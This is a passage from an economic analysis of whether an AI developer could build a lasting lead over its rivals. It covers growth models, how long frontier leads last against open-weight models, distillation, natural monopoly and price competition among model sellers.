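The two economies in the model also don't trade goods with each other, but companies do, and Anthropic rents much of its compute from the firms it might outcompete. Suppose a developer's customers pay it an extra $10 billion, and it spends $6 billion of this on a rival's cloud, leaving $4 billion for everything else. The rival spends much of its $6 billion in new revenue on chips and electricity, but when the contract ends it still owns the data centre, including hardware that the developer's money helped to buy.

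Trade can also help the follower's technology. If Microsoft's programmers can use Claude, Microsoft gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's lead without copying anything. This would lower *a* in the equations. Anthropic could refuse to sell to its rivals, but they might buy from OpenAI instead.

Sytsma also links investment in hardware to income, because he is writing about whole economies. A company can instead buy chips with money from investors who expect it to succeed later. When Anthropic started, it had no revenue and the large technology firms were earning hundreds of billions of dollars. That income gap was far more than hundredfold, but Anthropic still reached the frontier. A huge income gap doesn't lock the smaller company out as long as somebody is willing to finance it.

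The loop could be stronger for a company than for a country because an AI developer doesn't have to fund public services such as schools and pensions, so it can reinvest much more heavily. Sytsma's highest value of μ corresponds to an economy putting about 10 percent of its output into AI infrastructure each year, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation. Compute made up well over half of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Whether this heavier reinvestment outweighs the money that goes to suppliers depends on the developer's profit margins, which competition between several developers would reduce. RAND's model has only one follower and no price war, so it doesn't capture this effect.

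The model also assumes that AI can replace people in every job. Sytsma checks what happens if it can't. While people do a meaningful share of the work, additional AI adds less to output, which weakens any feedback loop that depends on deployment. Today's developers are still in this situation, so even a correct model of competition under AGI might overstate how fast the gap between them can grow now.

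### Can a follower act late?

Sytsma also tested what a follower can do after falling behind. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the point where the leader's income was first five times the follower's, and changed some of the numbers from then on.

He tried two strategies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to turn income into hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell, for example through technical standards and rules about what governments may buy. The table gives the share of runs in which each strategy prevented the hundredfold gap by year 20, and the average delay in the runs where it failed.

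| Strategy | Prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Delay | Prevented, no self-reinforcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 0.4 years | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6% | 0.9 years | 68% | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 12% | 1.3 years | 93% | 6.9 years |
| Strong containment | 1% | 0.1 years | 19% | 1.3 years |

A follower can still stop the leader quite late by denying it hardware if the leader's advantage comes from reinvesting its income, but it is mostly too late by then if the advantage comes from self-improving AI. Acting earlier helps, but even then strong denial prevents only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involve self-reinforcing technology.

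These results have weaknesses too. The figures without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs. Strong denial lowers *a* by just 0.06, while the positive values of *a* go up to 0.50, so it can end the self-reinforcement only in runs where *a* started below 0.06, which is 12 percent of the positive range. The low success rate probably reflects the choice of such a small reduction more than any general law that late action fails. A follower that stole the leader's best model, or a government that made the leader share it, would change *a* by much more.

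A cloud provider could do something like denial by refusing to rent a developer more computers, or something like containment by refusing to resell the developer's model. RAND's results suggest that refusing to rent computers would hurt the developer more. But an independent developer can look for another supplier, which a country under an effective chip embargo can't easily do, and the cloud provider would lose a very large customer.

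### When bigger means faster

Davidson's model uses only one equation. Countries' economies today grow roughly exponentially, and if two grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. He argues that AGI, meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, could end this pattern. An economy can't quickly turn its output into more adult workers, but it could use that output to make more chips and robots, which would do more work and so produce more output to spend on chips and robots.

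With this feedback, growth can become faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates it with

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a producer that is twice as big grows twice as fast.

Take two firms with outputs of $150 billion and $100 billion a year, and set *k* so that they begin by growing at 15 and 10 percent:

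| Years | Larger firm ($ billion) | Smaller firm ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 214 | 125 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 375 | 167 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 250 | 6 |
| 6.5 | 6,000 | 286 | 21 |

The larger firm's output would become infinite after six years and eight months. This can't happen, so the equation can hold only until the firm runs into some limit, such as the supply of energy. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges.

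The smaller firm takes three years and four months to reach $150 billion, and it stays that far behind in time, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. Davidson's footnote in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives a similar example. A country that is 50 percent bigger than another is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output later doubles every two years and the gap is still 14 years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as big.

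An AI developer with a four-month lead would have to fit the seven doublings into four months rather than 14 years, so its output would have to double about every 17 days. A lead in software can grow that quickly in an intelligence explosion, but factories and power stations take longer to build, and customers' habits take longer to change.

### Trade and copying

The equation also assumes that each producer's growth rate depends only on its own output, which is the first problem Davidson considers. Countries that trade can draw on each other's output, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country had the same AI and the countries producing the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States.

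The same applies to firms. If two firms with $100 billion each pool what they produce, they count as one firm with $200 billion and outgrow a firm with $150 billion. A producer can outgrow everyone else combined only if it starts with more than half of the total.

Davidson thinks the United States could reach half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if US output rose by a similar factor relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce about 70 percent of the total. No company produces close to half of world output, so a company would first have to get most of the way to half by some other means.

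The leader would also need to manage without its trading partners, or at least be able to threaten to stop trading with them. No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third. A country might accept this if its economy then doubled every year, since it would recover in about 19 months. But an independent developer that stopped trading with chip makers and cloud companies would have nothing to run its models on.

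Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can imitate it, which is usually easier. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per problem, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of a model that is for sale, or buy a robot and take it apart.

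A leading country would struggle to stop its technology from spreading because its companies profit from selling abroad. Each sale also teaches foreigners something about the technology, but the seller ignores this harm because it falls on the country as a whole. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent the spread.

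He expects a single company to find this easier, since one management can decide what to sell. That seems right, but a company has less income to rely on while it holds back. A country that bans exports can still sell to its own citizens, whereas a developer that withholds its best model from everyone has to persuade investors to pay for the next one.

Davidson also argues that the leader might not keep the profits, because AI that does mental work is most valuable in combination with factories, materials and manual workers, which are spread across the world. An American AI could show German workers how to build robots in a German factory. A company that was the only seller of such AI could charge monopoly prices, but if several companies sold it, they would undercut each other and the German manufacturer might keep most of the gains.

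### Could one company outgrow the world?

Davidson then asks whether a single company could produce more than everyone else combined. That would certainly amount to grade 3. Grade 1 requires far less, since a developer could earn more than Microsoft while producing a tiny share of world output.

The company first needs a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, and then keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. By then AI would do nearly all the world's mental work, so the company would control that work.

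But the company can't produce much without machines, buildings and vehicles. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital, by multiplying annual world output of roughly $100 trillion by four. Even at $1 trillion a year, the company couldn't buy more than everyone else owns. It would have to build capital that builds more capital, such as robots that make robots, before a rival caught up and ended its monopoly.

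Davidson generously assumes the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine more months of monopoly. If its capital doubles every month, after nine months it will have $512 trillion (2⁹ × $1 trillion), more than the world's $400 trillion.

The starting sum of $1 trillion isn't absurd, since Anthropic's prospectus lists commitments of $895.4 billion. But those commitments are for compute, and a data centre can't build another data centre. The monthly doubling is much harder to believe. Davidson's own estimate is that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. Growing from $1 trillion to more than $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so the company would need more than eight and a half years at that pace. If everyone else's capital grew by 3 percent a year in the meantime, the company would need about nine years.

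The doubling time a company needs depends on how long its monopoly lasts:

| Length of monopoly | Capital must double every |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 days |
| 9 months | 1 month |
| 2 years | 2.8 months |
| 5 years | 7 months |
| 8.6 years | 1 year |

The one-year estimate is rough, but *The Industrial Explosion* gives it some support. The essay reports that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. It estimates that self-replicating robots might double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking. Before then, AI could raise output by directing human workers better, perhaps tenfold in all. That is a little over three doublings, but the company would get them only if it controlled the factories where those people work.

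Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure by another method, which he explained to Moorhouse in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour cost nothing. He found that it could double roughly once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

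Free labour is a less extreme assumption than it sounds, at least for mental work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that even if the first AGI cost as much as human workers, it would cost a fraction of that within a year. But according to a comment introducing one repost of Moorhouse's interview, Binder shows that such growth is possible and says very little about how likely it is. If yearly doubling is optimistic, monthly doubling is even less likely.

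Davidson concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world but probably wouldn't. It would need a secure monopoly and very fast self-replicating machines, and governments would have to let it build an industrial base that it could turn to military use.

He later added a note that makes the scenario somewhat more likely. He now thinks the scenario should be timed from just after a software intelligence explosion rather than from AGI. By then the company's AI would be far more capable and might design machines that double much faster than once a year. The company would still need its monopoly to last while the machines multiply. If rivals caught up after four months, its capital would have to double every two weeks.

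Even a company that outgrew everyone else might not stay ahead. Davidson points out that a leader eventually reaches the limits of technology, and the others then catch up. To make its advantage permanent, it has to use its lead to take something others can't make more of. His example is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth and nobody owns the rest. A developer could do something similar on a much smaller scale by buying up scarce chips, power supplies and data centre sites while it has the best model, though today's large technology firms can bid for those too.

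## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leading model?

RAND's test for a permanent lead is whether the gap between leader and follower shrinks or widens. Several organisations now measure that gap for AI models, and they usually find that followers reach a given level two to eight months after the leader.

### Turnover at the top

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months.

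Some of these cases don't show a rival catching up, because a company overtook its own model. The website Globaia uses the same index but counts only the times first place passed from one company to another, and it lists 12. Its count is also more recent, since the top score has risen from 161 in June to 174. A company therefore keeps first place for two to three months on average.

Ranking first can also mean very little. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with 161 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. In data that Epoch AI published in May, the plausible range for GPT-5.5 Pro was 156 to 167, so a one-point lead could easily be noise. In the same data, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, 62 days after the first models reached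 that level.

### How to calculate a lag

Most measurements of the lag count the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first model above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. Its lag then grew by a day each day until a better open-weight model appeared.

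Epoch AI repeated this calculation for every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. This method favors the followers because it re-estimates the scores from many random samples of the test results and counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of them. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher than the leader's, the average lag is six months.

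The choice of tests matters even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, treats models like students sitting an exam. A model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. By this method DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old.

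Part of the reason is that CAISI includes private tests, which developers can't train their models to do well on. On a public programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 79 percent. On CAISI's private programming test, they solved 44 and 60 percent. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

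In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse.

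By December the newest figures were similar. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, was 177 days behind that same day, 3 December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with the leading closed models on cyber tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds an overall figure for the older model.

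| Follower | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index (Epoch AI) | 4 (6 if strict) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Five fields, some tests private (CAISI) | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June | Several fields, some tests private (CAISI) | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June | Cyber (AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, October | Cyber (Barry) | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | General index (Raschka) | 3 |
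| Amazon Ergo, December | General index (Raschka) | 6 |

The gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average at three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. AISI's range for cyber tasks was 6–10 months in 2025 and then fell to 4–7 months, but Barry's later figure is near the top of the newer range. In June 2026 Dborin, the founder of an AI company, extended a trend line and projected that open-weight models would catch up completely on 3 December. He noted in *Prediction* (2026) that the line came from a single index and that the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

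A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Raschka's figures show that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's level by 4 November, so Fable 5's lead over open-weight models lasted at most 148 days.

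An index can also make a trailing model look more useful than it is. DeepSeek's R1 was about four months behind the leading model in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because those models can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

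Most of the followers in these comparisons are Chinese companies with limited access to advanced chips. Google and Meta have far more hardware, and in spring 2026 their best models were much closer to the leading model. A developer that wants to reach grade 3 must outpace them too, so the two or three months between changes of leader matter more to it than the open-weight lag.

### How followers catch up

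Sometimes a rival needs only to know that an approach works. Raschka calculates that DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after a closed model first reached the same score. That dates the closed model's score to mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1 along with the graph that Davidson mentions. OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained o1, but its rivals could now use their chips to develop models that reason at length, without trying all the alternatives first. DeepSeek then published its own method, which made the next imitation even easier.

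A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Full solutions are the most useful because they contain the steps as well as the result. The follower can do this through ordinary paid access, unless the seller notices and blocks the account. But it can't start until the leader's model is on sale, and it then needs time to collect the answers and train on them.

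Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that test results support him. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the newest closed models at cyber tasks, although it does well at programming. Training on Claude's answers could produce this gap, since Anthropic blocks many cyber requests, but so could concentrating on ordinary programming. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

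Rivals may also make the same discovery on their own. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and in both models AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. OpenAI could hardly have copied a model Anthropic had only just announced. More likely, the two companies had similar chips, read the same research and tried similar things, and perhaps employed some of the same people at different times.

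Later developers also need less compute to repeat an old result because algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. At the lower rate, a developer that trains its model four months after the leader needs about 69 percent of the leader's compute, and one that trains a year later needs a third. At the higher rate, those figures are 46 percent and a tenth.

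Individual models in Epoch AI's data don't settle which rate is right. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the training compute, which is close to what the threefold rate predicts. But DeepSeek's updated R1 came out only three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched it with about an eighth of the compute. Even the tenfold rate would have cut the compute needed by less than half in that time. Distillation could account for some of the difference. Anthropic might also have used its compute less efficiently, and the compute figures are estimates.

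Finally, a rival could steal the model. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief with enough chips could run it immediately. To build the next model, the thief would still need the leader's methods or the people who know them.

### Models that stay in the laboratory

The measured lags cover only released models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make its estimate too low. Its data include a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that is marked as unreleased and has no score.

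Followers hold models back too, so what matters is the difference:

true lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 by release date. The true lag was the same if both companies waited equally long to release their finished models, but about five months if Anthropic waited four months and Moonshot waited one. The companies rarely publish the dates when their models were ready.

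Claude Mythos Preview gives outsiders an unusually good look at an unreleased model. Anthropic announced it in April but let only selected partners use it, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. CAISI could still test it, and in July published the following scores, in percent:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
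| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 57 | 41 | 38 | 21 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber puzzles) | 66 | 71 | 48 | 39 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 80 | 78 | 61 | 42 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 90 | 81 | 87 | 75 |

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did about as well or better on two of these tests, so Anthropic's lead on them lasted at most a few weeks after the announcement. On ExploitBench, the released models in CAISI's comparison were still well behind about three months later.

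Open-weight developers took longer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could also do this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a reason to emphasise the danger of Z.ai's models. They also don't claim that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview in every respect, so Anthropic's overall lead may have lasted longer than five months.

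Z.ai couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview, but the restriction doesn't seem to have delayed it much, since five months is about the usual lag for open-weight models. One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 was for sale, and a follower can learn from whichever strong model is available.

On this evidence, a lead over the best closed rival lasts between a few weeks and several months after the announcement, and a lead over open-weight developers lasts five months or more. The full internal lead also includes the time the leader had its model before announcing it, minus the time the rival held back its own. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one model, and mostly on its cyber abilities. Anthropic also chose to announce Mythos Preview, whereas a company that wanted to keep a large lead secret would not announce its model, so nobody could include it in such an estimate.

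### What would make a lead harder to copy?

Developers can make distillation less effective by hiding more of what their models do. Some already show customers only the answer or a summary instead of the model's full reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The magazine expects these defences, together with tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, to increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months, from three to six. It doesn't explain the basis for the nine-month figure, and Raschka's figure for December was still about three months.

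If the developer withheld the model altogether, rivals could not distill it or study it. But the case of Mythos Preview suggests that rivals with enough chips may catch up anyway.

A lead would be hardest to copy if the leading model needed more compute than almost anyone else could afford, because knowing how to build the model would then be of little use. China's developers already face a version of this problem. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

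This kind of barrier would protect Anthropic or OpenAI much less from the large technology firms, because Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the few companies that could still meet the requirement. But they would need to use the hardware well. Amazon has one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its best open-weight model was three months behind Moonshot's.

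## Would the market for AI models settle on one winner?

Rivals can usually match the leading model within months, but there may be only one company that sells enough to pay for building frontier models. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. Water supply is the usual example, because laying a second set of pipes under the same street adds a lot of cost without providing more water. A natural monopoly in AI models would probably take its owner to grade 1. It could also help with grade 3 if rivals ran out of money to keep up.

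### The case for a natural monopoly

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly. They were replying in part to a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed that little protected Google or OpenAI from new competitors.

People who expect a single winner argue mainly that training is a large fixed cost, while answering one more question costs very little. If training costs $5 billion, a developer with 50 million customers has to recover $100 from each, and one with 5 million has to recover $1,000. The bigger developer can therefore set a price at which the smaller one loses money.

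Vipra and Korinek added that one company can build several models more cheaply than several companies can build one each, and that chips, data and skilled researchers are all scarce. They also expected large gains from being first, if the leader kept spending on marketing and distribution. They thought the frontier might end up with one or a few producers, with intense competition among the weaker models behind it.

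Anthropic's accounts support the argument about costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue, down from just over a dollar a year earlier. Serving customers used another 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

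But an extra customer is cheap to serve only while the developer has spare chips. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute, so it has to rent more at short notice, which costs more than renting years ahead. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, yet the operating profit turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Some of that compute may have gone to research, so the figures don't show what it cost to serve an extra customer.

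As long as chips are this scarce, even a developer with a much better model can't take the whole market, because the customers it can't serve will buy from someone else.

### Does more use make a better model?

A developer can learn from its customers which answers they accept and where its model fails. If these lessons improve the next model, more people will use it and the developer will learn more. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, call this loop the data flywheel and work out when it leads to a single winner.

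Whether the market settles on one winner depends on how efficiently a developer learns from data and how quickly old data lose their value. If learning is fast enough compared with this loss, a small lead grows until one company dominates, even if nobody sells below cost or keeps competitors out. If learning is too slow, companies that are evenly matched stay that way.

Suppose a developer's lead attracts extra customers, and their feedback adds one point a month to the lead. The lead shrinks if ageing data take away a point and a half a month, but if they take away only half a point, it grows and attracts more customers. RAND's model has a similar condition, which compares learning from use with catch-up.

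Zhang and Zhang give a sound account of how a flywheel could work, but weak evidence that the AI market has one. They check their result with a simulation that, as they explain, contains no mechanism beyond those in their equations. The simulation can confirm that the equations produce a single winner above the threshold, but it can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic or OpenAI is on.

The equations also suggest that a richer company could make up for having less data. The new capability that a developer produces is

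*A* · [α*C*^ρ + (1 − α)*D*^ρ]^(γ/ρ)

where *C* is compute, *D* is data, *A* is the developer's productivity, α is the weight on compute and γ is the returns to scale. Zhang and Zhang set ρ at −0.2, which makes compute and data imperfect substitutes. If both have equal weight, a follower with half the leader's data needs about 2.2 times as much compute to produce the same improvement. With a tenth of the data, it needs about 80 times as much.

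The leader's data advantage is probably closer to twofold than tenfold, because *D* includes everything a model learns from, and much of that is public text that every developer can use. If so, the flywheel would hold back a small start-up far more than it would hold back Google, which can afford the extra chips.

Customers may also object when a developer keeps more of their data. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi lists data retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

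### How long does a model have to stay ahead?

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and, until a rival matches it, earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. The developer would need a five-month lead to recover the training cost. Since a company keeps first place for only two to three months on average, the developer would recover $2–3 billion before a rival caught up.

It can recover the rest only if it still earns enough once customers have an alternative. The table shows what share of the original $1 billion a month it would need to keep, if the model sells for six months or a year in total.

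| Months without an equal | Model sells for 6 months | Model sells for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 75% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

If the rival models were identical and customers cared only about price, the developers would undercut each other until prices barely covered the cost of serving. None of them would recover the cost of training, and some would have to give up. Near-identical models combined with high training costs could therefore lead to a monopoly, although similarity between models is usually a reason not to expect one. The survivor might be the company best able to fund its losses rather than the one with the best model. A large technology firm can cover years of losses from its other businesses, while an independent developer has to find investors willing to cover them.

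So far, losing first place hasn't been that costly. thezvi reports that many users disliked the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in the third quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent that quarter. This was far below the 145 percent growth of the quarter before, but customers didn't all leave for the best model.

### How easily do customers switch?

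Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". Customers' behavior is better evidence than a risk disclosure.

Very little ties customers to one AI developer. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) adds that 83 percent of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers paying by use rather than by subscription. Customers who pay by use can switch to OpenAI without cancelling a subscription.

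Customers who could leave Anthropic have mostly been buying more from it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends roughly $900, even after accounting for those who cut back or left. But this doesn't show that they buy only from Anthropic. If the group's total spending on AI rose from $100 to $2,000 that year, Anthropic's share would have fallen from 100 to 45 percent.

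More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than about six months old, so it has to win its market lead repeatedly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, adds that new models seem to set off its growth. This fits what Zhang and Zhang call the Red Queen effect. Customers compare models with each other, so a model loses value when a better one appears, even though it works as well as before. But the better model may come from the same company. When Anthropic replaces Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and its customers switch, the old model's revenue disappears without any rival gaining a sale.

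The clearest evidence on switching comes from Vercel, a platform that lets software developers send requests to many models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that open models handled more than half of the text on Vercel in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money.

Claude isn't an open model, so it must have handled less than half of the text. Since it received nearly two-thirds of the spending, its average price for the same amount of text was at least about twice the average for all the other models. If Claude handled only a quarter of the text, its average price was nearly six times theirs.

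Vercel users could switch models with little effort, and they still paid this premium. They presumably send routine work to cheap models and pay for Claude when mistakes would do more harm. The market therefore seems to have room for several sellers. But Vercel is only one platform, and its users chose a service designed to make switching easy. A bank that has spent months testing one model would probably be slower to switch.

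### How prices can fall while revenue rises

TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 percent in July 2026, and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. It also quotes an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research company, that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

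Morningstar's figure overstates how much developers' own prices have fallen. It tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, which was close to the best available in 2024 but is now ordinary. Many customers have since moved to better models, which cost more. Similarly, someone who always buys the newest laptop may pay the same each time, even though a laptop as fast as their old one now costs far less.

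Revenue is price times quantity, so it can rise even as prices fall if use grows enough. If the price falls by 20 percent, customers have to use 25 percent more to keep revenue the same. If it falls to a fifth of its original level, they have to use five times as much.

Such large increases are possible because cheaper AI changes how companies use it. A programmer who might ask a model one question at a time when the price is high can, at a fifth of the price, let it write ten versions of a program, test them all and keep the best. Use rises tenfold, so the programmer pays twice as much. Zhang and Zhang call this a structural Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, expects that total spending on AI wouldn't shrink even after a 90 percent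 price cut, as long as use keeps growing at its current pace.

Anthropic offers its own experience as evidence. After it cut the price of a model launched in November 2025, its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48 to 132 percent, according to The Irish Times. The price cut may have had little to do with this, because demand for Claude Code took off at around the same time. The newspaper also notes that cheap models have improved rapidly since then, which gives customers better ways to save money. Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, calculated that Anthropic's revenue rose by 88 percent in February 2026 but by only 4 percent in September.

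In a price war, profit matters more to the developers than revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A price war would have lowered that share. In September Anthropic made typical tasks about 40 percent cheaper for customers who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but it says it did so "while preserving our margins", partly because the new model is more efficient. It is too early to check that claim, because cuts made so late in the quarter could have had little effect on the third-quarter accounts.

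### Does it help to be first?

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the research on early entrants. A company that enters a market first can gain experience before its competitors, buy up scarce supplies, and win customers who later find it costly to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer at lower cost, wait to see what customers want, or enter when the technology changes and the pioneer is still committed to its old product.

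In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis tested how often pioneers stay ahead. Earlier studies had found that pioneers kept large market shares, but those studies left out the ones that had gone out of business. Golder and Tellis used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that 47 percent of the pioneers had failed. The average pioneer had a market share of about 10 percent. The companies that led their markets during the early years of growth did much better, and they had on average entered 13 years after the pioneer.

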